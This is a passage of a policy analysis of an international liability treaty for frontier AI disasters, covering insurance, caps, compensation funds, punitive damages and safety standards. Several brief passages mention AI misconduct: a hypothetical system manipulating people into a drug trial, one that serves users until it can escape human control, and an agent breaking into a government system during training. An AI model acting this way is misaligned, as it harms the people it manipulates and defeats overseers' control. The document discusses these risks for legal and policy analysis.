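The largest gap in those figures would be for open-weight models, whose developers may have no sales and no record of who runs the copies. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people. Hosting companies could report some of the use, but not use on private machines. Washington's rule would penalize open-weight developers, because a developer that could not prove its share would pay for the uncertainty. A rule that released companies whose logs showed no involvement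 would also penalize them, since they have no logs to show. An open-weight developer could then have to pay for most unexplained attacks, whether or not its model was responsible.

The argument that errors cancel out over many cases is also weaker for AI. It may hold for thousands of injuries from bad medical advice. But if developers share liability for a single attack that causes €100 million in damage, at least one innocent developer will pay, and there may never be enough similar attacks to balance the errors.

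Strict liability adds a further difficulty because the courts in the DES and asbestos cases all justified relaxing the rules partly by the defendants' actual or alleged wrongdoing. Under a strict liability convention, an AI developer might have to pay even though it was not careless and did not cause the damage. The Hoge Raad expressly left open whether its rule covers companies liable only under strict product liability law. At the least, the convention should exclude any developer whose model could not have carried out the attack.

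### Lower liability for developers that open their records

AI developers may be more like the two hunters than the DES makers, because only a few work at the frontier and they often have information that the victim lacks. The New York Court of Appeals explained that the hunters' rule works by forcing defendants who would otherwise stay silent to disclose what they know. DES makers could not help in this way because they kept no records of who took their pills, whereas a closed-model developer can search its logs.

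A convention could therefore combine the rules. A developer whose records proved that its model was not involved would pay nothing, which the New York rule does not allow. A developer that disclosed everything but still could not prove this would pay only its risk-weighted share. A developer that refused to disclose would be liable for its own share and for whatever the hospital could not collect from the others. Open-weight developers would owe only a share if they handed over the records they had.

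The three models in the example are again assumed to be equally risky. If the first two developers disclose and the evidence remains inconclusive, they pay €80 million between them and the hospital loses €20 million. If the second refuses to disclose, each pays €50 million and the hospital loses nothing. If the first proves that its model was not involved, only two models could have caused the harm, and the second developer's share rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

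This gives each developer a reason to keep good logs and show them to the court. The drawback is that the hospital may recover more when a developer is obstructive than when everyone cooperates. If both developers within reach clear themselves, the hospital will know that the third was responsible but will be unable to collect anything from it. An industry-wide pool could cover that loss, but charging the other two companies for it would be hard to justify after they had proved their models were not involved.

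## Setting caps, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Developers may accept a common pool more readily if the treaty also caps what each of them can owe. Nuclear operators are similarly held strictly liable, usually up to a cap. But the nuclear amounts would cover only 7.5 per cent of the loss in the invented case. A pool that every developer pays into could cover much more, but it would take years to fill.

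### Why strict liability usually comes with a cap

An insurer needs to know the most it could lose on a policy, and strict liability makes large claims harder to defend against. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear bargain to frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout argues that without a cap, the risk would be so large and uncertain that premiums would be prohibitive. As in the nuclear treaties, making only one company liable would also free up insurers' capacity, which would keep premiums down.

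A cap also helps governments agree, because A could tell its developers the most that joining would cost them.

The main objection to a cap is that it weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose the €20 billion disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and a safety measure costing €50 million would halve that chance. If the developer is liable for all the damage, the measure saves it €200 million on average. With a €700 million cap, the measure saves it only €7 million, and a company that cared only about its own costs would skip it. The cap is also a subsidy that appears in no government budget. Without the measure, victims and taxpayers bear an expected loss of €386 million a year above the cap.

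Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly argues that a developer facing certain ruin has no financial reason to care how much worse the damage gets. A cap set well above what the developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore be better than no cap and no insurance. Trout also thinks that raising a cap far above $200 billion would probably discourage development without making it safer, although the paper has no measurements to support this.

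This reply is convincing for a high cap, but not for one as low as the nuclear one. In the invented case, the developer could pay the whole €20 billion if A joined a treaty with no cap, and victims could collect €1 billion even if A stayed out. Getting A to join on the nuclear terms, worth €1.5 billion, would therefore gain victims only €500 million, so C and D should insist on more.

One solution is to set the liability cap higher than the compulsory insurance. For example, a developer could be liable for up to €20 billion but have to insure only the first €700 million. This would limit the insurer's exposure while keeping the developer's own assets at risk. The treaty could also remove the cap for a developer that had broken agreed safety standards.

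Whatever figure the drafters choose, they should index it to inflation. Governments agreed the current nuclear liability amounts in 2004, but the protocol containing them did not come into force until 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status list. Eighteen years of inflation had reduced their value before any victim could rely on them.

### What the nuclear layers would pay

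Tran's total of €1.5 billion per incident matches Article 3 of the current *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022), under which the operator pays first, then its state, and then all the parties together.

Tran describes the second layer as at least €500 million, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary gives that figure as a maximum. The second layer makes up the difference between the first layer and €1.2 billion, so a state that required its operators to cover €1 billion would owe only €200 million itself, and victims would still be guaranteed €1.5 billion.

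Article 8 entitles victims to full compensation under national law. But when the damage exceeds or seems likely to exceed €1.5 billion, a party may set equitable criteria for dividing the money. The simplest method is to pay the same percentage of every claim, so in the invented case a family that lost €40,000 would receive €3,000.

### The developer's own insurance

In November 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) shared a Financial Times article headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". His post was milder than the headline. It described liability insurance for developers as a possible market incentive for safety and "an option worth considering", but did not set an amount or mention a treaty.

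A convention could build on the small existing market for AI insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using material published by insurers. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Insurer or body | Product or exclusion | Limit or date |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability cover for AI agents, tied to an audit | $50 million |
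| Armilla | AI liability cover, including for invented answers | $25 million since January 2026 |
| Munich Re | Backing for a seller's guarantee that its model will perform | Sold since 2018 |
| Verisk | Standard wording that American insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies | From 1 January 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley | Broad AI exclusion for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary cover | Filed in late 2025 |

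Insurers took a public position on 461 combinations of threat and product, and claimed to cover just over half of them. Leung and colleagues warn that actual policies, as worded, would cover far fewer. They found no public product for losses that one model causes at many insured companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers may be able to absorb one very large AI loss, but cannot easily price a developer's mistake that produces claims from thousands of customers.

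Most insurers are exposed to AI risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that neither mentioned nor priced the risk. A hospital claiming under such a policy might be paid, or it might spend years arguing about the wording. Many insurers are adding exclusions for AI as they find this exposure.

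The largest limit in the table is less than a tenth of the €700 million nuclear minimum. Large companies usually combine policies from several insurers, and Trout and colleagues expect combined cover for a single business to reach billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They think private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, so both estimates may be optimistic.

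These are also only the limits that insurers offer, and they don't show how much cover any frontier developer has bought. A convention should require each developer to publish a certificate that names its insurer, the amount of cover and the exclusions.

Because the insurance market is still small, it is also risky to cap liability at the amount of insurance available. American law caps nuclear liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). If drafters had capped AI liability at AIUC's $50 million limit in 2026, a developer would have owed only that amount for a €20 billion disaster.

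### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent gives several reasons to make insurance compulsory. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, but it must pay an insurance premium now. The companies that train the most ambitious models may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and insurers can correct for this in the premiums they charge. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers might be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.

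Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. In most markets, an insurer has little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can use for free. Insurers would have to pool their capacity to cover catastrophic risks, which would largely remove this problem. American nuclear insurers already pool theirs, and their engineers regularly inspect reactors. Reactor operators also have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

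Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful, arguing in an article quoted by the Institute for Law & AI that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce safety risks. The nuclear comparison doesn't fully answer their objection, because an inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. Trout and colleagues accept that past claims will be a poor guide to a fast-moving technology, and want insurers to rely on repeated tests of each system instead. They also concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

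Compulsory insurance is therefore easier to justify as a source of money than as a substitute for regulation. Even then, the treaty has to ensure that the policy pays when victims need it. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at a customer's model provider until the industry can price that risk. This exclusion would leave the deployer in B without cover if the developer's model was at fault. The treaty should make the insurer pay the victim anyway, and let it recover the money from its customer.

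Insurers may also withdraw after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed, and its collapse halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. If the convention banned developers from operating without insurance, a similar withdrawal could shut down the whole industry, including companies whose models had caused no harm. Governments should therefore be able to sell temporary cover.

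A developer could also use other kinds of security, as the nuclear treaties allow. A rich company could place assets in a party state or issue a catastrophe bond, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money for compensation and the investors lose it. Such bonds usually cover natural disasters, which have little connection with the stock market. An AI disaster could also lower share prices, so investors would probably demand a higher return.

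### A pool paid by all developers

The American nuclear liability system has a layer of compensation paid by the industry as a whole, which the European nuclear treaties lack. Trout and colleagues put this layer at about $13 billion, on top of about $500 million of private insurance for the operator, with the government as a backstop to both. It is the layer most worth copying for AI, because it raises much more than the operator's insurance before drawing on taxpayers' money.

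Suppose the developers covered by the convention have a combined revenue of €100 billion a year and use 10²⁸ operations a year in training runs. The table shows what they would have to pay to fill the pool in five years, on top of the €1.5 billion from the nuclear layers. The figures are based on constant revenue and computing, and leave out interest and earlier payments to victims.

| Share of the €20 billion loss paid | Size of pool | Levy on revenue | Or charge per 10²⁶ operations | Family that lost €40,000 receives |
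|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | None | None | None | €3,000 |
| 25% | €3.5 billion | 0.7% | €7 million | €10,000 |
| 50% | €8.5 billion | 1.7% | €17 million | €20,000 |
| 100% | €18.5 billion | 3.7% | €37 million | €40,000 |

A levy of 1.7 per cent would be noticeable but probably bearable for a profitable company. A company that was losing money would have to raise more capital to pay it. The 3.7 per cent levy would cover this disaster in full, but only if no incident occurred in the first five years.

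A charge on revenue would be easier to collect than one on computing, because auditors already check revenue and governments can tax sales to their own residents even when the developer is abroad. But a developer that gives away its model might pay almost nothing, however dangerous the model was. A charge on computing would apply to that developer before release, provided the state where it trains the model cooperated. If a state that hosts most training runs stayed out of the convention, the other states might have few to charge.

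Neither base rewards safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the same criticism of the fees that American reactor operators paid for government cover. Those fees depended on the reactor's maximum power, so operators saved nothing by being careful. Trout proposes a fee for each training run, based on the amount of computing and experts' estimates of the risk. The computing figure would be adjusted for better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

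Experts would estimate the chance of particular disasters and also predict how the other experts would answer. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, they would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would take part, since they know the most about their models, but they have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and would fine companies that colluded.

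The idea is clever, but it would be a risky basis for a treaty. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Governments would also be reluctant to see their national champion billed hundreds of millions of euros on the basis of a survey. A simpler start would be a flat levy with a discount for developers that pass independent safety tests.

Trout's programme also differs from a compensation pool in that the fees would help pay for safety research, while the government would promise to cover the losses. The more developers supported a research project, the more the government would contribute. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave €1 million, the government would add €12 million, but if one developer gave €4 million, it would add nothing. The research might well prevent some disasters, but victims in C and D would have to rely on A's promise to pay because there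 would be no reserve to claim from.

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi propose a compensation fund modelled on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. Every AI company would have to join and pay in advance, riskier companies would pay more, and no money would come from outside the industry. The fund would compensate people whose claims would probably fail in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too complex or expensive.

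The Erdélyis prefer that companies pay in advance, so that the money is available when victims need it. Collecting it after a disaster would add to the companies' losses in an already bad year. The Erdélyis thought a crisis large enough to empty the fund was highly unlikely and so saw no need for later contributions, though they allowed that this might change. A convention for disasters like the hypothetical one cannot assume that such a crisis is so unlikely.

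Collecting the money after a disaster is especially risky in an industry with so few companies. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. If three developers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market shared an €8.5 billion bill, the largest would owe €4.25 billion. If it had also caused the disaster, it would owe its own damages while losing customers. If it then couldn't pay, the pool would lack half its money. It seems safer for developers to pay €3.5 billion in advance and give bank guarantees for the other €5 billion.

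### Money from the developer's state and the other parties

Public money is the fastest to arrange, because a government can promise it without first building up a fund. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a framework like the Price-Anderson Act, arguing that AI is too unpredictable for ordinary insurance. Tran fears that public cover encourages carelessness, but this may depend on its design. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a well-designed government backstop can work like a tax on the risk a company creates, while a badly designed one creates "severe moral hazard". A government should therefore charge its developers for the guarantee, and charge riskier developers more.

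The parties must also agree how to divide the last layer. Article 12 of the Brussels convention divides 35 per cent of the bill according to each country's share of the parties' combined economic output, and 65 per cent according to its share of their reactor power. An AI treaty could replace reactor power with computing power used for training. If A had half the four countries' combined output and 90 per cent of the computing power, it would pay 76 per cent of the €300 million, or €228 million. If D had 10 per cent of the output and trained no models, it would pay €10.5 million. This seems fair, since D still benefits from the fund.

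Under Article 12bis, the last layer grows when a new country joins, in proportion to the newcomer's size relative to the existing members. If B, C and D started with a €300 million layer and A joined afterwards, the layer would grow to about €2.2 billion. A would owe about €1.6 billion of it, seven times what it would have owed as a founding member. The other three would also pay more, about €520 million between them instead of €300 million. Victims would gain, but the rule could discourage A from joining. Drafters should limit the increase if they hope to bring in a major AI producer later.

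### Who runs the fund and who gets paid first

The Brussels convention has no central fund. The country whose courts hear the claims warns the other parties when the damage seems likely to exceed the first two layers of compensation. Only that country can call for the last layer and pay it out. When the reactor is in another country, it must advance the second layer and can then claim the money back.

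This could work badly for AI. D might have to raise hundreds of millions of euros while its hospitals were still without power, then wait for A to repay it. If courts in both C and D heard claims, claimants in the two countries could also compete for the same money. An AI convention would do better with a small secretariat that collects the levy, holds the reserve and pays both countries under one set of rules.

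The Erdélyis would put public authorities in charge, initially through the existing regulator for each industry. That may work for harm from a faulty lending system, but a frontier model can damage a hospital and a bank on the same day, so the convention needs a single fund. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers. Its members would have reason to watch one another, but also to resist paying victims. Developers could advise on the levy and safety tests, while people they do not employ decide claims.

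Public money under the Brussels Supplementary Convention covers damage in the territory of its parties and some damage at sea. A victim elsewhere may have rights under the Paris Convention but no share of this money. The same rule for AI would give D a good reason to join. The fund should also pay uninsured victims before insurers seeking reimbursement, or much of the reserve could go to the insurers.

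Under the Erdélyis' scheme, anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. That is reasonable when the fund pays in full, but a family that accepted €3,000 would be giving up a €37,000 claim. The fund should take over only the part of the claim it has paid, leaving the family free to pursue any remainder the developer still owes.

A fund that is too small can also pay some kinds of claim first, instead of paying every claimant the same percentage. Suppose deaths and injuries account for €1 billion of the €20 billion loss, and the nuclear layers provide €1.5 billion. If the fund pays those claims first, an injured patient with a €40,000 claim receives the full amount. Everyone else shares the remaining €500 million, so a family that lost €40,000 in income because of the blackout receives about €1,050. Most people would probably accept that order, but the treaty should state it in advance,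 because C and D may have very different proportions of injured patients and closed factories.

Late claims also need protection. Under the Brussels rules, injury claims count for thirty years, and an AI disaster could cause illness that doctors recognise only years later. If the fund spends everything in the first year, those patients will get nothing. Holding back a tenth of the money would leave €150 million for them, but if everyone received the same percentage, the family that lost €40,000 would initially get €2,700 instead of €3,000.

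## Losses too large for any fund to pay

The nuclear layers and the largest industry pool would together pay the whole €20 billion loss in the invented case. If the loss were €10 trillion, the same money would cover 0.2 per cent of it, and a family that lost €40,000 would receive €80. Losses of that size are possible. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that an AI system might be used to spread a more contagious and deadly virus.

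A treaty cannot guarantee compensation for losses beyond some size, because no developer or insurer has trillions of euros to spare. Governments can borrow, but if the disaster strikes every member country at once, the taxpayers who repay the debt are also the victims. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil adds that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a much smaller catastrophe might leave the courts unable to function.

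Liability beyond what a developer can pay adds no deterrence either. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €10 trillion catastrophe, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would reduce the world's expected losses by €500 million. A developer with €30 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so the measure would reduce its own expected losses by €1.5 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend €10 million on it. Its managers may well have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, including that the worst ones would kill them too, but a liability treaty would not strengthen those reasons.

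### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders because its assets are too small or out of reach. This can happen without a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the Californian company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Parents in several states sued, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and led some of them to take their own lives. Early in 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant that had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several of these cases. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that at the end of July the Colorado settlements still needed a judge's approval. Character filed for bankruptcy on 12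 October.

The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, and the company might have failed even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Character spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

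The bankruptcy matters for a treaty because so little was left for claimants. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that on 2 December Character announced it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million and license its technology to Disney for another $20 million, if a judge approved. The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, so families with unpaid claims would generally have to share the proceeds with other creditors and could not pursue the buyer.

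Much of the company's value had already gone. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report drawing on Reuters, says that 66 of Character's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years, about four times the cash from both deals. The judge did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so the court may consider those separately.

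The developer's €30 billion in the invented case could shrink in the same way if most of it reflected the skill of its staff and investors' hopes of future profit. A treaty should therefore require the developer to place security with an outside party before any harm occurs. The families were also lucky to have a second defendant, Google, which they could not have sued if a convention had channelled every claim to Character. This is another reason to ban suits against other companies only when the developer has placed enough security.

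### Extra damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before one happens, when they cause accidents small enough to compensate. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a drug with severe side effects. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their losses. Weil would add punitive damages, a sum beyond those losses, because the accident shows that the system could have done something far worse.

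The extra damages depend on the probability of the catastrophe and the probability of a smaller accident that the company can pay for. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is €1 billion. Nobody can collect that money after the catastrophe, so courts must collect it when a smaller accident happens. If the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing such an accident, the extra damages must be €1 billion divided by 1/100, or €100 billion. The developer then faces an expected cost of €1 billion, equal to the expected loss it imposes on everyone else.

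But a developer with €30 billion can't pay €100 billion. Weil acknowledges that extra damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only 10 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, but if there are 1,000, they can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. The example has 100 payable accidents for each catastrophe, so a developer with €30 billion would take full account of harms up to about €3 trillion.

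The table shows how the extra damages for one accident change with the two probabilities. The catastrophe always costs €10 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Payable accident: 1 in 10 | Payable accident: 1 in 100 | Payable accident: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €100 million | €1 billion | €10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | €10 billion | €100 billion | €1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | €100 billion | €1 trillion | €10 trillion |

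The developer could pay the sum in only four of the nine cells, and nobody knows which cell is right. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents gave 25 per cent or more. Those answers concern AI as a whole, but a judge would need a figure for one model. Judges in C and D could hear the same evidence and choose figures that differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better ways of estimating these risks, but a treaty signed before they succeed would have to rely on guesses.

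The method also depends on near misses becoming known. The Medicare breach cost very little, but a court might decide that an agent that would break into a government system could have done enormous damage elsewhere. Extra damages would give developers a reason to hide even incidents that did almost no harm. Some dangerous systems may also give no warning. Weil describes one that serves its users reliably until it detects a chance to escape human control. Extra damages would be least effective against this sort of system.

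If drafters still want extra damages, they should send the money to the compensation fund, since a hospital that lost €10 million has no good claim to another €100 billion. They would also have to exempt the payment from any cap. Weil rejects the capped nuclear model for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people rather than prevent catastrophes. Even without a cap, courts in many countries may refuse to enforce a foreign punitive award.

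Charging for the risk in advance would be simpler. The developer could afford €1 billion before release, although it could never pay €100 billion after an accident. Trout's proposed fee for each training run works roughly this way. Setting the fee also requires a guess about the chance of catastrophe, but not about the chance of smaller accidents, and a single body could apply the same method to every developer. The fee would still not compensate anyone for a €10 trillion loss.

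### Making rivals pay

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and bases it on American guaranty associations, through which insurers meet the obligations of a member that fails.

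Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, the number of parameters in their models and their revenue from AI. All three inputs measure a company's size better than its carefulness, so the formula would need a discount for passing independent safety tests, as would a levy for an industry pool.

The main purpose is to change how competitors treat one another. At present, a developer that spends time and computing power on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. If developers had to pay for their rivals' disasters, they would have a reason to share safety tools with those rivals and press them to accept outside audits. Friedman expects developers might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices.

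Suppose three developers with €30 billion each share liability, and one of them causes €50 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, the other two pay €10 billion each, and the victims recover in full. If the damage is €100 billion, all three companies go bankrupt and the victims still lose €10 billion. If it is €10 trillion, the three together cover 0.9 per cent of the loss. Shared liability among three such companies therefore covers losses only up to about three times what one can pay. The rivals' incentive to watch one another stops growing at the same point, because they can't lose more than they own.

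Making healthy companies insolvent could do further damage, since hospitals and banks may depend on their models. A treaty could limit each rival's contribution to, say, a tenth of its assets. That would raise €6 billion from the two rivals in the example, which is useful but much less than the proposal seems to offer.

Friedman gives more attention to the worry that a developer will be careless if others pay for its mistakes. The usual solution is to make the developer spend all its own money first. Friedman sees a drawback in this, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or might lose its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company. It can also be hard to tell when a company has exhausted its assets. Character's staff, for example, moved to Disney before its creditors had been paid anything from the sale. One alternative is for rivals to start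 paying once losses exceed a fixed sum, but as a loan that the responsible developer must repay.

Making companies pay for a competitor's disaster also does not by itself give them access to the competitor's unreleased models or test results, and few developers would willingly show these to rivals. This limits how well companies can monitor each other. Independent auditors could inspect the models and results instead, and tell the other companies only whether a developer had passed.

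Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that meet to discuss safety could use the meetings to keep prices high, or to shut out a newcomer by calling it dangerous. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Sharing test methods is an easy case. An agreement to delay a launch is much harder, because it may be the most useful safety measure available but also most resembles a cartel.

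A convention could help with some of this. An American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia, but a convention could require every party to grant one on the same terms. It could also bring in more companies to share the cost. Friedman admits that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold the first developer liable. Common rules on strict liability would make that less likely.

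But applying the scheme across borders also makes it harder to accept. A court in C would order a company to pay for a disaster caused by a competitor in another country, perhaps one that the company's own government regards as a strategic rival. An American developer might have to pay for a Chinese developer's mistake, even if neither government would let the other's auditors inspect its companies. Developers in countries outside the convention would not have to pay, which would give them an advantage over those that did. A regional version among a few allied countries seems more realistic, although it would leave out some of the developers that most need watching.

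### What regulation has to do first

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause but lets them decide whether to take the risk. When the possible loss is far more than a developer can pay, someone else has to make that decision before the model can do the damage. Weil accepts that if warning shots are rare, governments may need a prior approval system like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines.

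Weil is otherwise sceptical of detailed safety rules, arguing that developers don't know how to make advanced systems safe and that regulators know even less. This is a good argument against telling developers how to build a model, but a weaker one against requiring permission to release it, because a regulator can refuse a model that nobody has shown to be safe. The regulator also needs a less precise estimate of the risk than a court that awards extra damages. If the rule forbids any model with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe, the regulator can reject one without working out whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

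A regulator needs the power to inspect and stop training runs as well as to approve models for sale, because approval at sale comes too late if a model breaks into other systems during training, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case. It must decide whether to approve an open-weight model before the weights are published. The same checks should apply to models that governments run, because officials usually respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages, as Weil notes.

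Regulators will make mistakes too. Friedman warns that they work far more slowly than developers, and that a rule based on a fixed model size may soon miss dangerous smaller models. Regulators may also favour their own country's companies. If country A approves a model because it will benefit A's economy, much of the danger may fall on countries C and D, whose governments had no say in the decision.

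## Tying liability to international safety standards

If A's regulator alone decides whether a model is safe, C and D bear the consequences of its mistakes. States could instead agree on a common safety standard and tie the liability treaty to it in one of four ways. A developer that broke the standard could lose its liability cap or face a presumption against it. A developer that met the standard could pay less into the compensation fund. Or the treaty could admit only states that had joined a safety treaty. The nuclear and oil treaties offer precedents, but as of the end of 2026 there is no agreed AI standard that a treaty could refer to.

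### A cap that depends on safe conduct

*Catastrophic Liability*, by Aidan Kierans and three colleagues, proposes that an American federal body certify developers' safety practices and that the law cap the liability of developers that comply. Certification would be voluntary, with the cap as an incentive. The paper cites the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability as a model, although American reactor operators need a licence whether or not they want that cap.

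The old oil regime is a closer precedent. According to the preamble to IOPC Funds' *1971 Fund Convention* (1971), the fund was meant to compensate victims fully and to relieve shipowners of some of the cost of their liability. Under Article 5.3, the fund could refuse some or all of that relief if the ship had not complied with listed safety treaties. The penalty therefore fell on the owner, not the victims. States amended the convention in 1992, so the clause is a historical model.

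An AI treaty could similarly cap liability at €700 million for developers that meet the standard and remove the cap for those that don't. But a developer that filed a required report two weeks late shouldn't owe €20 billion for a disaster that the report could not have prevented. The cap should be removed only if the breach contributed to the damage, and the developer should have to prove that it didn't. Removing the cap would also do little to deter a company with few assets, since a developer worth €1 billion would lose at most another €300 million.

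A breach could also remove the protection that channelling gives to other companies. The 1999 liability protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste makes the exporter or the disposer strictly liable. Anyone else who contributed to the damage by failing to follow the convention's rules is also liable. Under a similar clause for AI, a deployer that switched off required monitoring could be liable along with the developer if this contributed to the harm.

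### Presumptions and discounts

The presumption that follows a breach would matter mainly where the treaty reduces liability for misuse. That presumption depends on a list of required tests, which an agreed standard would supply.

A discount on the levy rewards safe conduct every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue pays the 1.7 per cent levy, or €340 million. A 25 per cent discount for meeting the standard would save it €85 million a year. If the developer lost its €700 million liability cap, a €20 billion disaster would cost it an extra €19.3 billion. If its managers put the chance of such a disaster at 2 per cent a year, the cap is worth €386 million a year to them. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, the cap is worth only €19.3 million a year, less than the discount, which is a good reason to use both incentives.

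The discount also reduces the fund's income. If every developer earned it, a pool designed to fill in five years would take six years and eight months.

### Joining a safety treaty first

The 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1998) requires some states to belong to a safety treaty. Under Articles XVIII.1 and XIX.1, a state with a nuclear installation, as defined in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, can join only if it also belongs to that safety convention. States without an installation are exempt. If a state with an installation leaves the safety convention, its membership of the compensation convention ends the same day under Article XXII.3, although Article XXIII keeps the rules in force for earlier accidents.

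An AI liability convention could require countries with frontier developers to join a safety treaty as well, while letting other countries join the convention alone. This would prevent a country with frontier developers from receiving other countries' money for its accidents while refusing to help prevent them.

Under this clause, a state that stayed in the safety treaty but ignored it would keep its place in the liability convention. If a state left the safety treaty, victims would bear part of the penalty, because that state would no longer have to enforce judgments for later accidents. A better clause would end the departing state's right to contributions from the other parties but keep its duty to enforce judgments for several more years.

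The condition also gives A a second treaty that it could reject. i-law's entry on the Basel protocol, *Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*, shows that states had to belong to the parent convention to sign the protocol, and lists it as not yet in force. A parent treaty therefore doesn't guarantee that states will accept liability, though the membership rule may not have caused the delay.

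The order of the treaties also matters. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a working reactor, to come into force. It did so in October 1996, nearly a year before states adopted the compensation convention, whereas AI drafters would be writing the liability treaty before a safety convention.

### Compliance as a full defence

Some developers would want more than a cap. Under a full defence, a developer that proved it had met the standard would owe nothing.

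Immunity for developers that meet the standards would reward care more directly than any discount. Developers would know before release what they had to do, and insurers could check that they had done it. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that clear rules let responsible developers invest without facing unpredictable claims, although it recommends a cap rather than immunity. A state might also find it much easier to join a treaty that held only its careless companies liable.

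The main objection to a compliance defence, as to a misuse defence based on safeguards, is that people harmed by a careful developer's AI would get no compensation from the developer. They could also lose compensation from governments. Article II.2 of the IAEA text applies the compensation system only to damage for which an operator is liable. If an AI treaty copied that wording, a compliant developer would owe nothing, so governments would owe nothing either.

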